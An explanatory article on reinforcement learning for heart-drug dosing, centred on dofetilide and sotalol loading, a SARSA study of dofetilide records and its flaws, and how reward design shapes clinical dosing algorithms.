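# Reinforcement learning for drug dosing in cardiology, and the safety of learning from patients

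## Starting a heart drug as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a number that scores their results. Its best-known successes are in board and video games, where programs have beaten the best human players. Drug dosing also involves a series of decisions, because a doctor gives a dose, watches how the patient responds and picks the next dose accordingly. Researchers have tried the method on drugs that heart specialists and intensive-care doctors adjust in this way: antiarrhythmics, which steady the heartbeat; anticoagulants, which slow clotting; diuretics, which drain excess fluid; and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A program can lose millions of games while it learns to play, but it can't learn dosing by the same trial and error because bad doses can harm patients.

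Doctors give dofetilide, an antiarrhythmic, for atrial fibrillation, but it can itself set off a fatal arrhythmia, so they start it in hospital. The first doses, called loading, take about three days. The patient takes roughly six capsules, and doctors check an electrocardiogram (ECG) after each one before deciding on the next.

### How the drugs work and how they go wrong

In atrial fibrillation, disorganised electrical activity makes the upper chambers of the heart, the atria, quiver instead of contracting together. The pulse becomes irregular and often fast, and many patients feel tired or breathless. The risk of stroke also rises, because blood can pool in the atria and clot.

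Doctors use dofetilide and sotalol to restore the heart's normal rhythm (sinus rhythm) or to maintain it. Both drugs act on the recovery phase of the heartbeat. A heart muscle cell lets positive charge in when it fires, and it must let positively charged potassium out before it can fire again. One of the currents that carry potassium out is IKr, the rapid component of the "delayed rectifier" current. According to *TIKOSYN (dofetilide) Capsules*, the drug's 2016 US Food and Drug Administration label, dofetilide blocks IKr and no other recovery current to any relevant degree. Blocking IKr makes the cell take longer to recover. In the atria, this is the intended effect, because the stray impulses of fibrillation keep reaching tissue that cannot yet respond, and they die out.

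The ventricles, the main pumping chambers, have the same channel, so their recovery slows too. On an ECG the delay appears as a longer QT interval, which runs from the start of the ventricles' activation to the end of their recovery. Because the interval also changes with heart rate, doctors mostly use a corrected value, the QTc. The QTc rises linearly with the concentration of dofetilide in the blood. In healthy volunteers, each extra nanogram per millilitre raised it by 15 to 25 milliseconds (ms) after the first dose and by 10 to 15 ms after three weeks.

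Reiffel (2021), in *Antiarrhythmic Drugs for Atrial Fibrillation*, explains how a long QTc can lead to a life-threatening arrhythmia. The longer a ventricular cell takes to recover, the more likely it is to misfire before it has finished, which is called an early afterdepolarisation. Dofetilide and sotalol also make recovery more uneven across the ventricles, which helps a misfire spread. The result can be torsades de pointes, a rapid rhythm that may degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping.

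Most patients who take these drugs never develop this problem. Reiffel explains this by "repolarization reserve". The heart has several potassium currents, and when a drug blocks one, the others can often compensate. People who lack this reserve may have a normal ECG until they take the drug, so a baseline test cannot identify all of them. Low potassium or magnesium, failing kidneys, a slow heartbeat and female sex all add to the risk. The risk also rises when treatment succeeds and fibrillation stops, which Reiffel considers the most dangerous moment. There is a pause before the normal rhythm takes over, probably the longest gap between beats that the patient will ever have, and a long gap lengthens the recovery of the next beat.

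A lower dose would be safer but less effective. In two placebo-controlled trials reported in the FDA text, the estimated chance of still being in sinus rhythm after six months was 62% and 71% on 500 micrograms twice daily, 50% and 56% on 250 micrograms, and 37% and 26% on placebo. The benefit and the danger both come from blocking the same current, and both rise with the dose.

Sotalol is also a beta-blocker, so it slows the heart, and its effect on the QTc grows as the heart slows. Under the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for sotalol (2022), a patient whose baseline QT interval is 450 ms or less starts at 80 mg twice daily, and the doctor may raise the daily total by 80 mg every three days as long as the QTc stays under 500 ms. With dofetilide, by contrast, the doctor starts at the highest dose the kidneys allow and can only lower it.

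### The dofetilide label, step by step

Pfizer sells dofetilide as Tikosyn. The drug's current label and its leaflet for patients, Pfizer's *Medication Guide* (2023), both date from August 2023. Pfizer's *Dosage and Administration* gives the following dosing procedure.

1. Before the first dose, staff measure the QTc as an average over 5 to 10 beats. If it is above 440 ms, the patient must not have the drug.
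2. They calculate creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys clear the blood. For a man it is (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × serum creatinine in mg/dL). For a woman they multiply the result by 0.85.
3. They read the starting dose off the table below.
4. They give the first dose and begin continuous ECG monitoring.
5. Two to three hours later they measure the QTc again. If it has risen by more than 15% from baseline, or stands above 500 ms, they cut the dose to the level in the last column.
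6. They repeat the measurement two to three hours after each of doses two to five. Pfizer recommends no further reductions on account of the QTc at this stage. If it passes 500 ms at any time after the second dose, they stop the drug.
7. Monitoring lasts at least three days, or 12 hours after the return to normal rhythm if that comes later.

| Creatinine clearance (mL/min) | Starting dose (micrograms) | Reduced dose after the first check |
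|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | 500 twice daily | 250 twice daily |
| 40 to 60 | 250 twice daily | 125 twice daily |
| 20 to under 40 | 125 twice daily | 125 once daily |
| Under 20 | Do not give | |

Patients whose ventricles conduct abnormally have higher limits (500 ms at baseline, 550 ms afterwards). When the heart rate is under 60 beats a minute, staff use the uncorrected QT. Doctors may also choose a lower dose than the procedure gives. If they later raise the dose, the patient has to return to hospital for another three days.

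Among patients on the recommended regimen, the FDA text gives 4 cases of torsades in 525, or 0.8%. The rate was also 0.8% across all 1,346 trial patients with atrial fibrillation or similar arrhythmias, for whom Pfizer's *Warnings* lists 11 cases, against none on placebo. The rate rose steeply with dose: one case among 388 patients on 250 micrograms twice daily (0.3%), six among 703 on more than that and up to 500 (0.9%), and four among 38 on doses above 500 (10.5%). Before the investigators began to set doses by kidney function, 6 of 193 patients had torsades (3.1%); afterwards, 5 of 1,153 did (0.4%). This before-and-after comparison rests on only eleven events, and the 0.4% probably understates the drug's risk because many of those patients were on the trials' lower doses.

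The timing of torsades explains the three-day period. Ten of the 11 cases occurred in the first three days of treatment. Torsades was more common in a trial of patients with heart failure, affecting 25 of 762 (3.3%), and 19 of those 25 cases occurred in the first three days. The drug's blood level also takes about three days to stop rising. In two large trials of patients with weakened hearts, all of whom started treatment under monitoring, dofetilide did not increase deaths (36% died on dofetilide and 37% on placebo).

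### Loading at home

A three-day admission is expensive and patients dislike it, so some now start sotalol at home. LaBreck, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Home Sotalol Initiation for the Management of Atrial and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, reviewed the records of 263 people who started the drug as outpatients between September 2020 and June 2023. The American College of Cardiology's *Home Sotalol for Arrhythmia Management Using Remote ECG Monitoring* (2024) describes the protocol. Patients had to have a normal baseline QTc, stable kidney function, and acceptable potassium and magnesium levels. They took home a hand-held six-lead ECG recorder. After each dose, a pharmacist reviewed the recording and changed the dose if the protocol required it. The usual QTc limit was 500 ms.

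Of the 263, 260 finished the three days. Two of the others stopped because of dizziness and fatigue, and one because of a mild lengthening of the QTc. One patient died four days after starting, but the investigators judged sotalol an unlikely cause. They compared the group with 28 people who had started in hospital. Similar proportions had stopped the drug within 30 days (8% at home, 7% in hospital), but doses changed in only 5% of the home patients, against 21.4% of the inpatients. The home patients may have needed fewer changes, or one short recording after each dose may catch less than continuous monitoring does. A retrospective comparison with 28 people cannot establish which explanation is right.

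*Outpatient Initiation of Sotalol*, a review of the evidence by Agarwal and Lypourlis (2026), reports that none of the 263 patients in the home group had torsades. The true rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, because when an event does not occur in *n* patients, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. The review puts the general risk of torsades on sotalol at 1 to 4%, so these patients, who were selected for being at low risk, could still have a risk at the bottom of the ordinary range.

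Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of outpatient commencement of sotalol*, studied a larger group of 880 Australian outpatients and saw no ventricular arrhythmia, fainting or death in the first week. By the same arithmetic, the limit falls to about 0.3%. But ten patients developed a marked lengthening of the QTc, and in five of them it appeared after the first week, in one case after more than three years. A three-day hospital stay would have missed those five, as would a three-day home protocol. Shelig, Alzubi and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of the safety of outpatient sotalol initiation in clinical practice*, pooled three observational studies with 1,248 patients, found that outpatient starts appeared safe, and called for large randomised trials. Their total equals the sum of these two studies and a third study of 105 patients with implanted heart devices, so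 the meta-analysis presumably counts the same people again and adds no independent support.

Official guidance has changed less than practice. Sotalol still carries a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind, that doctors should start it under continuous monitoring. In the *AIM‐AF* physician survey, 39% of US and 66% of European respondents nonetheless started it outside hospital. The US guideline, in Guideline Central's *Atrial Fibrillation 2023 Update* (2023), calls a monitored start "reasonable" for sotalol. It gives its strongest recommendation to the three-day admission for dofetilide, which the drug's label also requires.

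### Loading as a Markov decision process

Starting a heart drug involves looking at the patient, choosing a dose, seeing what happens and choosing again, whether a doctor, a pharmacist with a protocol or a program makes the choices. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. Levy, Biswas and colleagues (2019) used this description to apply reinforcement learning to dofetilide loading in *Applications of machine learning in decision analysis for dose management for dofetilide*.

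An invented patient will serve to introduce the terms. She is 68, weighs 70 kg and has a serum creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL, so her creatinine clearance is 66 mL/min and her starting dose is 500 micrograms. Her six doses might run like this:

| Dose | Latest QTc (ms) | Rhythm | Action (micrograms) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | Fibrillation | Give 500 | 0 |
| 2 | 485 | Fibrillation | Reduce to 250 | 0 |
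| 3 | 472 | Fibrillation | Continue 250 | 0 |
| 4 | 476 | Fibrillation | Continue 250 | 0 |
| 5 | 480 | Sinus | Continue 250 | 0 |
| 6 | 478 | Sinus | Continue 250 | 0.6 |

The *state* is the information the program has about her when it has to choose, which here is the dose number, the latest QTc, the rhythm, the current dose and the kidney function. The *action* is the dose decision. The *reward* is the number that scores the result. Here it is 1 if she goes home on 500 micrograms, 0.6 if she goes home on 250, 0 if her doctors stop the drug, and −20 if she has torsades. The 0.6 has some basis, since 250 micrograms achieved between half and two-thirds of the improvement over placebo that 500 did in the two placebo-controlled trials. Somebody has to pick the −20 without any such evidence.

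A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Pfizer's procedure is nearly a policy, because a nurse can work out the dose from a QTc, a kidney value and a dose number. It would have kept this patient on 500 micrograms at the second dose, because her QTc of 485 ms was under 500 ms and only 13% above her baseline. Her doctor was free to choose a lower dose and did so.

Was that a good decision? The reward for the second dose itself is zero either way, so the answer depends on the rewards still to come. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Seen from the second dose, the total to aim for is

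R₂ + γR₃ + γ²R₄ + γ³R₅ + γ⁴R₆

where R₂ is the reward that follows the second dose, and so on. With γ at 0.5, a reward after the sixth dose counts for about 6% of its face value, and the program will hardly care whether the patient goes home on the drug. With γ at 1 it counts in full, which makes more sense for a process that is over in three days.

The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the expected value of this total if the program takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Suppose, with probabilities invented for the purpose, that continuing on 500 micrograms gives her a 70% chance of going home on that dose, a 29% chance that her QTc passes 500 ms and her doctors stop the drug, and a 1% chance of torsades. Suppose that on 250 micrograms the chances are 95%, 4.8% and 0.2%. With γ at 1:

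- Q(continue 500) = 0.70 × 1 + 0.29 × 0 + 0.01 × (−20) = 0.50
- Q(reduce to 250) = 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.048 × 0 + 0.002 × (−20) = 0.53

Reducing wins, narrowly. Had the penalty for torsades been below about 16, continuing would have won, with the same patient and the same risks.

A program doesn't know those probabilities at the start, so it has to estimate the Q-values from experience, which it can get in two ways. In *online learning* the program acts while it learns. It would choose this woman's second dose, use the next ECG to adjust its Q-values and then choose her third dose, so its own decisions would produce the data. In *offline learning* the program only studies records of past patients, whose doctors chose the doses. Her six doses are six rows in that file. Researchers call the doctors' pattern of choices the *behaviour policy*. The file shows what happened to her on 250 micrograms,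 but not what would have happened on 500.

*Exploration* means trying an action other than the one the program currently estimates to be best, in order to learn about it. Without exploration, a program with the two Q-values above would always reduce the dose in this state. If the 0.50 were a bad estimate, based on, say, three unlucky patients, the program would never collect the data to correct it. An exploring program would sometimes keep a patient like her on 500 micrograms, and the patient would carry the risk. An offline program cannot explore, so it can learn only from whatever variety the doctors' own choices happened to contain.

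### The Markov assumption

The word "Markov" stands for an assumption: given the present state and the chosen action, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. In symbols,

P(next state, reward | present state, action) = P(next state, reward | all states and actions so far)

Much of the method's convenience depends on this assumption. If it holds, the program can score the second dose by adding its immediate reward to the Q-value it already has for the third, without following each patient's whole course of treatment separately.

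Whether it holds depends on what the state includes. A QTc of 485 ms is more worrying after the first dose than after the fifth, because after the first dose the blood level still has further to rise. A state containing only the QTc would be the same in both cases. This is easy to fix by adding the dose number, as in the example.

Some gaps can't be repaired this way. Suppose the patient's family doctor had prescribed trimethoprim with sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination, for a bladder infection, and nobody at the hospital recorded it. Trimethoprim blocks the route by which the kidneys remove dofetilide, and the label forbids taking the two together. In the FDA text, four days of the combination raised total exposure to dofetilide by 103% and its peak level by 93%. On those figures, 250 micrograms would affect her roughly as 500 would affect a patient not taking the antibiotic.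 The records show the same state for both patients, so the program gives them the same Q-value, an average that is wrong for each. Her history might have revealed the problem. If her QTc kept rising after her doctor halved the dose, an attentive doctor would ask what else she was taking, but a program whose state holds only the latest QTc lacks the earlier readings that show the rise.

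## The dofetilide study and what its algorithm learned

Levy and colleagues used the records of 354 patients who started dofetilide at six US medical centres between July 2014 and September 2018. They collected the data after each hospital stay, so the patients' own doctors made every dosing decision and the program could only learn offline. A loading counted as successful if the patient received at least five doses and went home on dofetilide, at any dose. Loading succeeded in 310 patients and failed in 44.

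The patients received 2,037 doses. Doctors reduced 144 of these (7.1%), and 204 patients stayed on their starting dose throughout. The researchers excluded 14 patients whose doctors had raised the dose, because the label's procedure only allows reductions.

The team first used ordinary statistics to look for factors associated with success, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a value below 1 means that success was less likely in the first group. For a dose reduction the ratio was 0.19, so the odds of going home on the drug were about a fifth of what they were without one. Because this association was so strong, the team chose dose-reduction decisions as the target of its machine learning.

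### Models that could not predict the doctors

The first attempt used supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers to predict the answers for new ones. Here the answer was whether the doctor lowered the dose. Since doctors left the dose unchanged 92.9% of the time, a model that always predicts no change would be right equally often but miss every reduction.

None of the six published models improved on that. Four of them, including a logistic regression and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), correctly identified no dose reductions. A boosted decision tree found 3% of them. The model that predicted the most reductions copied the decision from the most similar dose in the training data. It found 17% of the reductions, but 86% of those it predicted were false, and its accuracy fell to 86%. In their January 2019 preprint, Levy and colleagues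 also listed neural networks among the methods that failed.

This is a little surprising, because Pfizer's procedure ties the early reduction to the QTc. But doctors may depart from the procedure, and their reasons may not have been in the data. Levy and colleagues concluded that copying human decisions might be the wrong goal, and that reinforcement learning might do better because it works towards a result. They cited the board game Go, in which a program that learned entirely by playing against itself beat an earlier one trained on human games. They acknowledged, though, that their own program could not learn by trying out doses, because it had only existing records to learn from.

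### Eight states

The researchers had 25 characteristics for every dose, which could combine into too many states for a table of Q-values. They therefore used *k*-means clustering, which sorts similar records into a chosen number of groups. They settled on eight groups and treated each one as a state. The program had two actions, to keep the dose or to lower it.

The clusters mostly reflect which dose in the sequence the patient was on and how large it was. Cluster 3, for example, contains only first doses of 500 micrograms, and cluster 5 contains only fifth and sixth doses, mostly of 250 micrograms. Blood pressure history also had a large influence. Clusters 1 and 7 both consist of second and third doses of 500 micrograms, but none of the patients in cluster 1 and all of those in cluster 7 had a history of high blood pressure.

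The QTc had much less influence, although the label's procedure depends on it. Its average ranged only from 444 to 486 ms across the eight clusters, while the standard deviation within each cluster was about 35 to 47 ms. Patients at 440 ms and 510 ms could easily share a state, and the program would then have to treat them alike. No policy built on these states could follow the rule to stop the drug when the QTc exceeds 500 ms.

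### The SARSA update, with numbers

The algorithm was SARSA, whose name lists the five things it uses at each step: state, action, reward, next state, next action. It goes through the records dose by dose and corrects one Q-value at a time:

Q_new(S, A) = Q_old(S, A) + α × [R + γ × Q(S′, A′) − Q_old(S, A)]

S and A are the present state and action, R is the reward, and S′ and A′ are the state and action at the next dose. The bracket contains the new estimate from the record, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next dose, minus the old estimate. The *learning rate*, α, sets how much of this difference the program adds to the old estimate. All the Q-values start at 0.

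Levy and colleagues set the reward at −10 for the last dose before the drug was stopped and 0 for every other dose. Take a learning rate of 0.1, and suppose that a patient in some state keeps the same dose and her doctors then stop the drug. There is no next dose, so the discounted term is zero:

- After the first failure: 0 + 0.1 × (−10 − 0) = −1.0
- After a second failure from the same state and action: −1.0 + 0.1 × (−10 + 1.0) = −1.9

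If every such dose ended in failure, the value would gradually approach −10. Each dose that does not end in failure moves it back towards zero. Over many patients, the value therefore fluctuates around −10 times the share of these doses that end in failure.

The penalty reaches earlier doses through the discount factor. Suppose that the Q-value stands at −1.0 after the first failure, that γ is 0.2, and that another patient now passes through the dose before it. Nothing bad has happened yet, so the reward is 0, but the next dose carries a value of −1.0:

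0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.2 × (−1.0) − 0) = −0.02

If more patients took the same path, this value would settle at −0.2, because the discount counts only a fifth of the next dose's value. One dose earlier, the first update would be 0.1 × 0.2 × (−0.02), or −0.0004. At the second dose, a penalty of −10 after the sixth dose counts as only −0.016.

The next action, A′, is whatever the doctor did next. SARSA therefore estimates the results of the doctors' own practice, not the best possible practice; the textbook section *On-Policy Learning* says it "estimates the value of the policy being followed". The book gives the example of a robot that sometimes moves at random. If the shortest route runs along the top of a staircase, SARSA counts the falls that the random moves would cause and learns a route further away. In the dofetilide records, the Q-value of "keep" estimates the result of keeping the dose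 now and then doing what these doctors usually did. If the doctors tended to give up too early, this would lower the Q-value of every action that came before.

Such values can still be useful. If "lower" has a better value than "keep" in some state, choosing it there and following the doctors afterwards should improve on what the doctors do now. That inference needs reasonable estimates for both actions, but the records contain few reductions.

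### Testing the 96.1% agreement

The team trained the table on 1,627 doses and compared its choices with the doctors' on the remaining 410. Its choices differed from theirs on 16, or 3.9%, and the abstract presents the other 96.1% as the algorithm's accuracy in predicting dosing decisions.

The algorithm's result is less impressive when compared with a rule of always keeping the dose. At the overall rate of 7.1%, a test set of 410 doses should contain about 29 reductions, so that rule would disagree with the doctors about 29 times. The algorithm disagreed 16 times, or about 13 fewer. If the test set happened to contain only 16 reductions, the algorithm did no better than the rule. The researchers reported how many reductions each supervised model found, and the same count for this algorithm would have settled whether it did better.

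There is also reason to doubt that such a table could beat the simple rule by much. It gives one answer for all the doses in a cluster, so it can improve on "always keep" only in clusters where doctors lowered the dose more often than not. The smallest cluster has 184 doses, so at least 93 of the 144 reductions would have to fall in a single cluster for the table to gain anything, and more if that cluster were larger.

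Agreement also varied widely with the number of clusters. The algorithm matched the doctors on 336 of the 410 doses (82%) with six clusters but on only 98 (24%) with four, so with four it must have chosen to lower the dose most of the time. The team also tried a version without clusters, which calculated Q-values as a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics. It did as well as the eight-cluster table under some settings, but its results changed sharply under others and its weights were unstable.

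Even a perfect match with doctors' decisions would only show that the program does what doctors do. If doctors lower the dose too late, a program that matches them will too. Where their decisions differ, the comparison can't show whether the program or the doctors were right. Levy and colleagues conceded that consistency with actual decisions "may not be the ideal approach" to finding the best model.

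Researchers still use the measure. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) includes agreement with clinicians among its tests of a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors. *medR* (2026) counts agreement only among patients who survived, which at least takes the outcome into account. But mildly ill patients tend to survive under many different treatments, so matching their doctors is weak evidence of good treatment.

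### Reading the Q-table

Levy and colleagues reported the Q-values they obtained with a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.2. The table below lists these values with the contents of each cluster.

| Cluster | Number of doses | Place in the course | Dose (micrograms) | Q(keep) | Q(lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241 | 2nd or 3rd | 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 229 | 4th | Mostly 500 | −0.0057 | 0.0 |
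| 3 | 255 | 1st | 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 287 | 5th or 6th | 500 | −0.00002 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 369 | 5th or 6th | 250 or 125 | −0.227 | −2.26 |
| 6 | 251 | 3rd or 4th | 250 or 125 | −0.021 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 184 | 2nd or 3rd | 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 221 | 1st or 2nd | 250 or 125 | −0.00015 | 0.0 |

The usual way to turn such a table into a policy is to take the action with the higher value. In clusters 2, 4, 6 and 8, that action is "lower". Those four clusters hold 988 doses, nearly half the total. Doctors made only 144 reductions, so even if all of them were in these clusters, the policy would differ from the doctors' decisions on at least 844 doses, or 41% of the total. This is inconsistent with the 3.9% figure. Levy and colleagues do not explain how they chose actions from the table, so they may have used another rule, such as keeping the dose unless the difference was large. The two actions are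 tied in clusters 1, 3 and 7, so they must have used an unstated rule there too.

Every reward in this study is either 0 or −10, so the best value an action can have is 0, which is also the value every action starts with. If no doctor in the training records ever lowered the dose in cluster 4, "lower" stays at 0, while "keep" has been tried hundreds of times and its occasional failures have brought its value slightly below 0. The algorithm then ranks "lower" above "keep" only because nobody tried lowering the dose.

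An online program would soon try the action and correct its estimate, and programmers sometimes set high starting values to encourage such trials. An offline program can't try the action, so the mistake stays. If the researchers had started the table at −10 instead of 0, the untried action would have looked like the worst one available, even with the same patient data. Later researchers developed corrections for this problem.

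Some of the zeros probably have another cause. The label calls for reductions early in the course, so many of the 144 reductions should lie outside cluster 5, yet the value for "lower" is exactly 0.0 in all seven other clusters. Doctors may have lowered the dose there with no penalty following in the training data, or the discount may have made the penalty small enough to round to zero. The printed table doesn't show how many times each action occurred, so readers can't use it to tell a safe action from an untried one.

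Cluster 5 is the only one with a sizeable penalty (−2.26), and Levy and colleagues drew their main practical lesson from it: lowering the dose late, in a patient already on a reduced amount, is very unlikely to succeed. At a learning rate of 0.05, five failures in a row bring a Q-value from 0 to −10 × (1 − 0.95⁵), which is also −2.26. Other sequences could produce a similar number, but the match suggests that the lesson may be based on about five doses.

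The small Q-values are even less reliable. With a fixed learning rate of 0.05, one failure moves a Q-value from 0 to −0.5, and each uneventful dose afterwards moves it about 5% closer to zero. After about 87 of these doses, the value is −0.0057, which is the value reported for "keep" in cluster 2. The differences between clusters could therefore reflect how recently a failure appeared in the file as much as how often failures occurred.

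### What counted as failure

The penalty applied whenever doctors stopped the drug, even though they often stopped it to follow the safety rules. Rast, Whitebloom and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Factors Associated with Unsuccessful Dofetilide Initiation*, reviewed 223 patients who went through the standard procedure at one hospital. In 57 of them (25.6%), the QTc passed 500 ms and doctors stopped the drug, as the procedure requires. Levy and colleagues' reward would score all 57 as failures, although the monitoring had worked as intended.

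The −10 penalty would give the same score to a patient whose heart stopped and a patient whose doctors acted in time. *Safety of oral dofetilide for rhythm control of atrial fibrillation* (2015) reports both outcomes in a larger Cleveland Clinic series. Of 1,404 patients, 17 (1.2%) had torsades during loading. Ten of them had a cardiac arrest, and one died. Doctors stopped the drug in 105 patients because of torsades or a long QTc, and at least 88 of those patients had not had torsades.

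The dofetilide study did not count torsades as an outcome, and its program could not choose to stop the drug. The program could improve its score only by making doctors less likely to stop it. A patient sent home with a QTc of 498 ms scored 0, the maximum, and so did a patient sent home on 125 micrograms and still in fibrillation. At least until its patients began to collapse, a hospital that ignored long QTc readings would score better than a careful one.

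### Why dose reductions predicted failure

Doctors lower the dose when the QTc has risen too far, which is also a reason to stop the drug. The odds ratio of 0.19 is therefore subject to *confounding*, a distortion that arises when the reason for a treatment also affects the outcome, and isn't by itself a reason to leave the dose alone. To see how strong confounding can be, suppose that 100 of 500 patients are unusually sensitive to dofetilide, and that doctors notice most of these and lower their doses.

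| Patients | Went home on the drug after a reduction | Went home on the drug without one |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (100) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Others (400) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 361 of 380 (95%) |
| All (500) | 67 of 100 (67%) | 369 of 400 (92%) |

In this example, a reduction helps sensitive patients and does not harm the others. Yet over the whole group the odds ratio for success after a reduction is 0.17, close to the real study's 0.19. A program that cannot distinguish sensitive patients from the rest would learn to avoid the action that helps them. A similar difference between patients may explain the odds ratio of 5.0 for doses of 500 micrograms, which is relative to patients on 125 micrograms, who generally received that dose because their kidneys were failing.

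The same team met this problem with the related drug sotalol. Biswas, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Multicenter Analysis of Dosing Protocols for Sotalol Initiation*, followed 213 patients, of whom 20 did not go home on the drug. Patients whose dose never changed had 6.6 times the odds of going home on it, though with so few failures the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 32.7. Doctors stopped sotalol in eight patients because it did not work, in seven because of a long QT interval, in four because of a slow heartbeat and in one for another or unknown reason. Doctors often raise the dose of sotalol, so a change might mean that the drug was failing or that it was acting too strongly. The researchers tried to correct for the recorded reasons behind each change, but they could not correct for reasons that nobody recorded. They concluded that only a prospective trial with a dosing protocol fixed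 in advance could show whether changing the dose led to failure or signs of failure led doctors to change the dose.

Other figures in the dofetilide study also need to be read with care. Levy and colleagues report in their abstract that coronary artery disease strongly predicted failure, with an odds ratio for success of 0.33, yet the disease was more common among patients who succeeded (21.9%) than among those who failed (15.9%). The figures for heart failure conflict in the opposite direction. The regression gives an odds ratio for success of 1.8, but heart failure was more common among the patients who failed. Rast and colleagues found heart failure strongly linked to stopping the drug, with five times the odds.

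More data would not remove the confounding. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), researchers applied offline reinforcement learning to drugs that prevent clotting, using a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. The learned policy appeared slightly better than the doctors' own by the standard method of evaluation. The apparent gain grew when the researchers added a reward for an intermediate outcome. They then examined whether the gain reflected better treatment or confounding built into the reward.

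### The case for a prospective study

Levy and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They had no data on long-term outcomes, including the return of fibrillation and drug toxicity, and they called the absence of torsades from their data a limitation "of obvious importance". They had a modest number of measurements for each patient and none of the continuous monitoring data. Above all, because their program could not explore, they could not tell whether its preferred actions were the best ones, or whether reducing the dose earlier might have kept more patients on the drug.

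The team argued for going further partly because of cost. A patient who spends three days in hospital and leaves without the drug gains nothing from the stay. If doctors could tell by the fourth dose that a course would fail, they could end it a day sooner, and if they could tell at the start, they could begin with a smaller dose. The team proposed to apply the algorithm prospectively as a decision aid and to improve it with the results.

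A prospective study could answer the question about dose reductions if something other than the doctor's worry determined who received one. Two similar patients with a QTc of 485 ms would have to receive different doses. The printed table is a poor starting point because some of its recommendations for a lower dose may come only from untried actions. Late in the course, following it would also always mean keeping patients who are already on 250 or 125 micrograms at the same dose, even with a QTc above 500 ms.

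## Turning clinical goals into rewards and penalties

Levy and colleagues wanted more patients to leave hospital on dofetilide, and a penalty for stopping the drug was a simple way to express that goal as a number. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a study of sepsis treatment, points out that the reward is a program's only measure of how good its actions are. If the designers leave a harm out of the reward, the program is not trained to avoid it.

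### Final outcomes and running scores

The simplest reward is a single score at the end of treatment. Komorowski and colleagues used one in 2018 for a program that chose fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure often collapses. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2022), the program received +100 if the patient survived, −100 if the patient died, and nothing before that. A reward like this must also specify how long the patient has to survive. Komorowski and colleagues counted deaths in hospital or within 90 days. *medR* tests the same reward with survival until discharge from intensive care, so a patient who dies a week after discharge counts as a success.

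A final score measures what matters most to patients, but it gives little information about single decisions. If a patient dies after 20 dose changes, the −100 doesn't show which change did harm, or whether any of them did. The program has to work that out by comparing many patients who received different doses at the same point. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) notes that this takes a great deal of data, which is a problem for a program that can learn only from a fixed set of records. The problem is worse when the outcome is rare. At the 0.8% rate on dofetilide's label, a group of 354 patients, the size of the dofetilide study, would have about three cases of torsades.

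Many researchers therefore give the program a score after each decision. For anticoagulants, the obvious basis for the score is a clotting test. Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, scored each day by whether the INR was in range. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a similar reward for heparin, based on another clotting test, the aPTT.

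In *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the researchers trained a neural network to predict the risk of death from a patient's current measurements. The reward was the fall in the predicted log-odds of death from one set of measurements to the next. If the predicted risk fell from 20% to 10%, the reward would be ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.10/0.90), or about 0.81. This lets the program receive rewards before the patient dies or is discharged. But a vasopressor that raises blood pressure might lower the predicted risk, and so produce a reward, without treating the infection.

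Designers can also subtract points for a specific harm or an unwanted action. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes low blood pressure during surgery. *Applying Reinforcement Learning in Treatment Strategies for Cardiogenic Shock Patients* (Pallarès López, 2021), a master's thesis on simulated patients whose hearts pump too little blood, penalizes overworking the heart.

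| Study | Treatment | Reward | Not in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | Dofetilide | −10 for the last dose before stopping, otherwise 0 | Torsades |
| Petch and colleagues | Warfarin | +1 for each day with the INR at 2.0 to 3.0, otherwise 0 | Strokes and bleeds |
| Nemati and colleagues | Heparin | Highest with the aPTT at 60 to 100 seconds | Clots and bleeds |
| Komorowski and colleagues | Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis | +100 for survival, −100 for death | Lasting organ damage |
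| Adiyeke and colleagues | Fluids and vasopressors in surgery | +15 without kidney injury, −15 with it, −1.75 for each spell of low pressure | Death |
| Pallarès López | Support of a failing heart (simulated) | 0 to +1 for blood flow, minus penalties for strain and for each change | Side effects of particular drugs |

Rewards that combine a final score with running scores must be designed so that the small, frequent scores don't outweigh the final one. *DeepEN* (2025), on tube feeding in intensive care, describes rescaling the running scores over each patient's whole stay. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), on sepsis treatment, gives +15 for survival, −15 for death and −10 for breaking treatment guidelines. It also gives a running score of −2 × tanh(change in lactate), because lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.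 The tanh function keeps any number between −1 and 1, so the lactate score at each step stays between −2 and 2.

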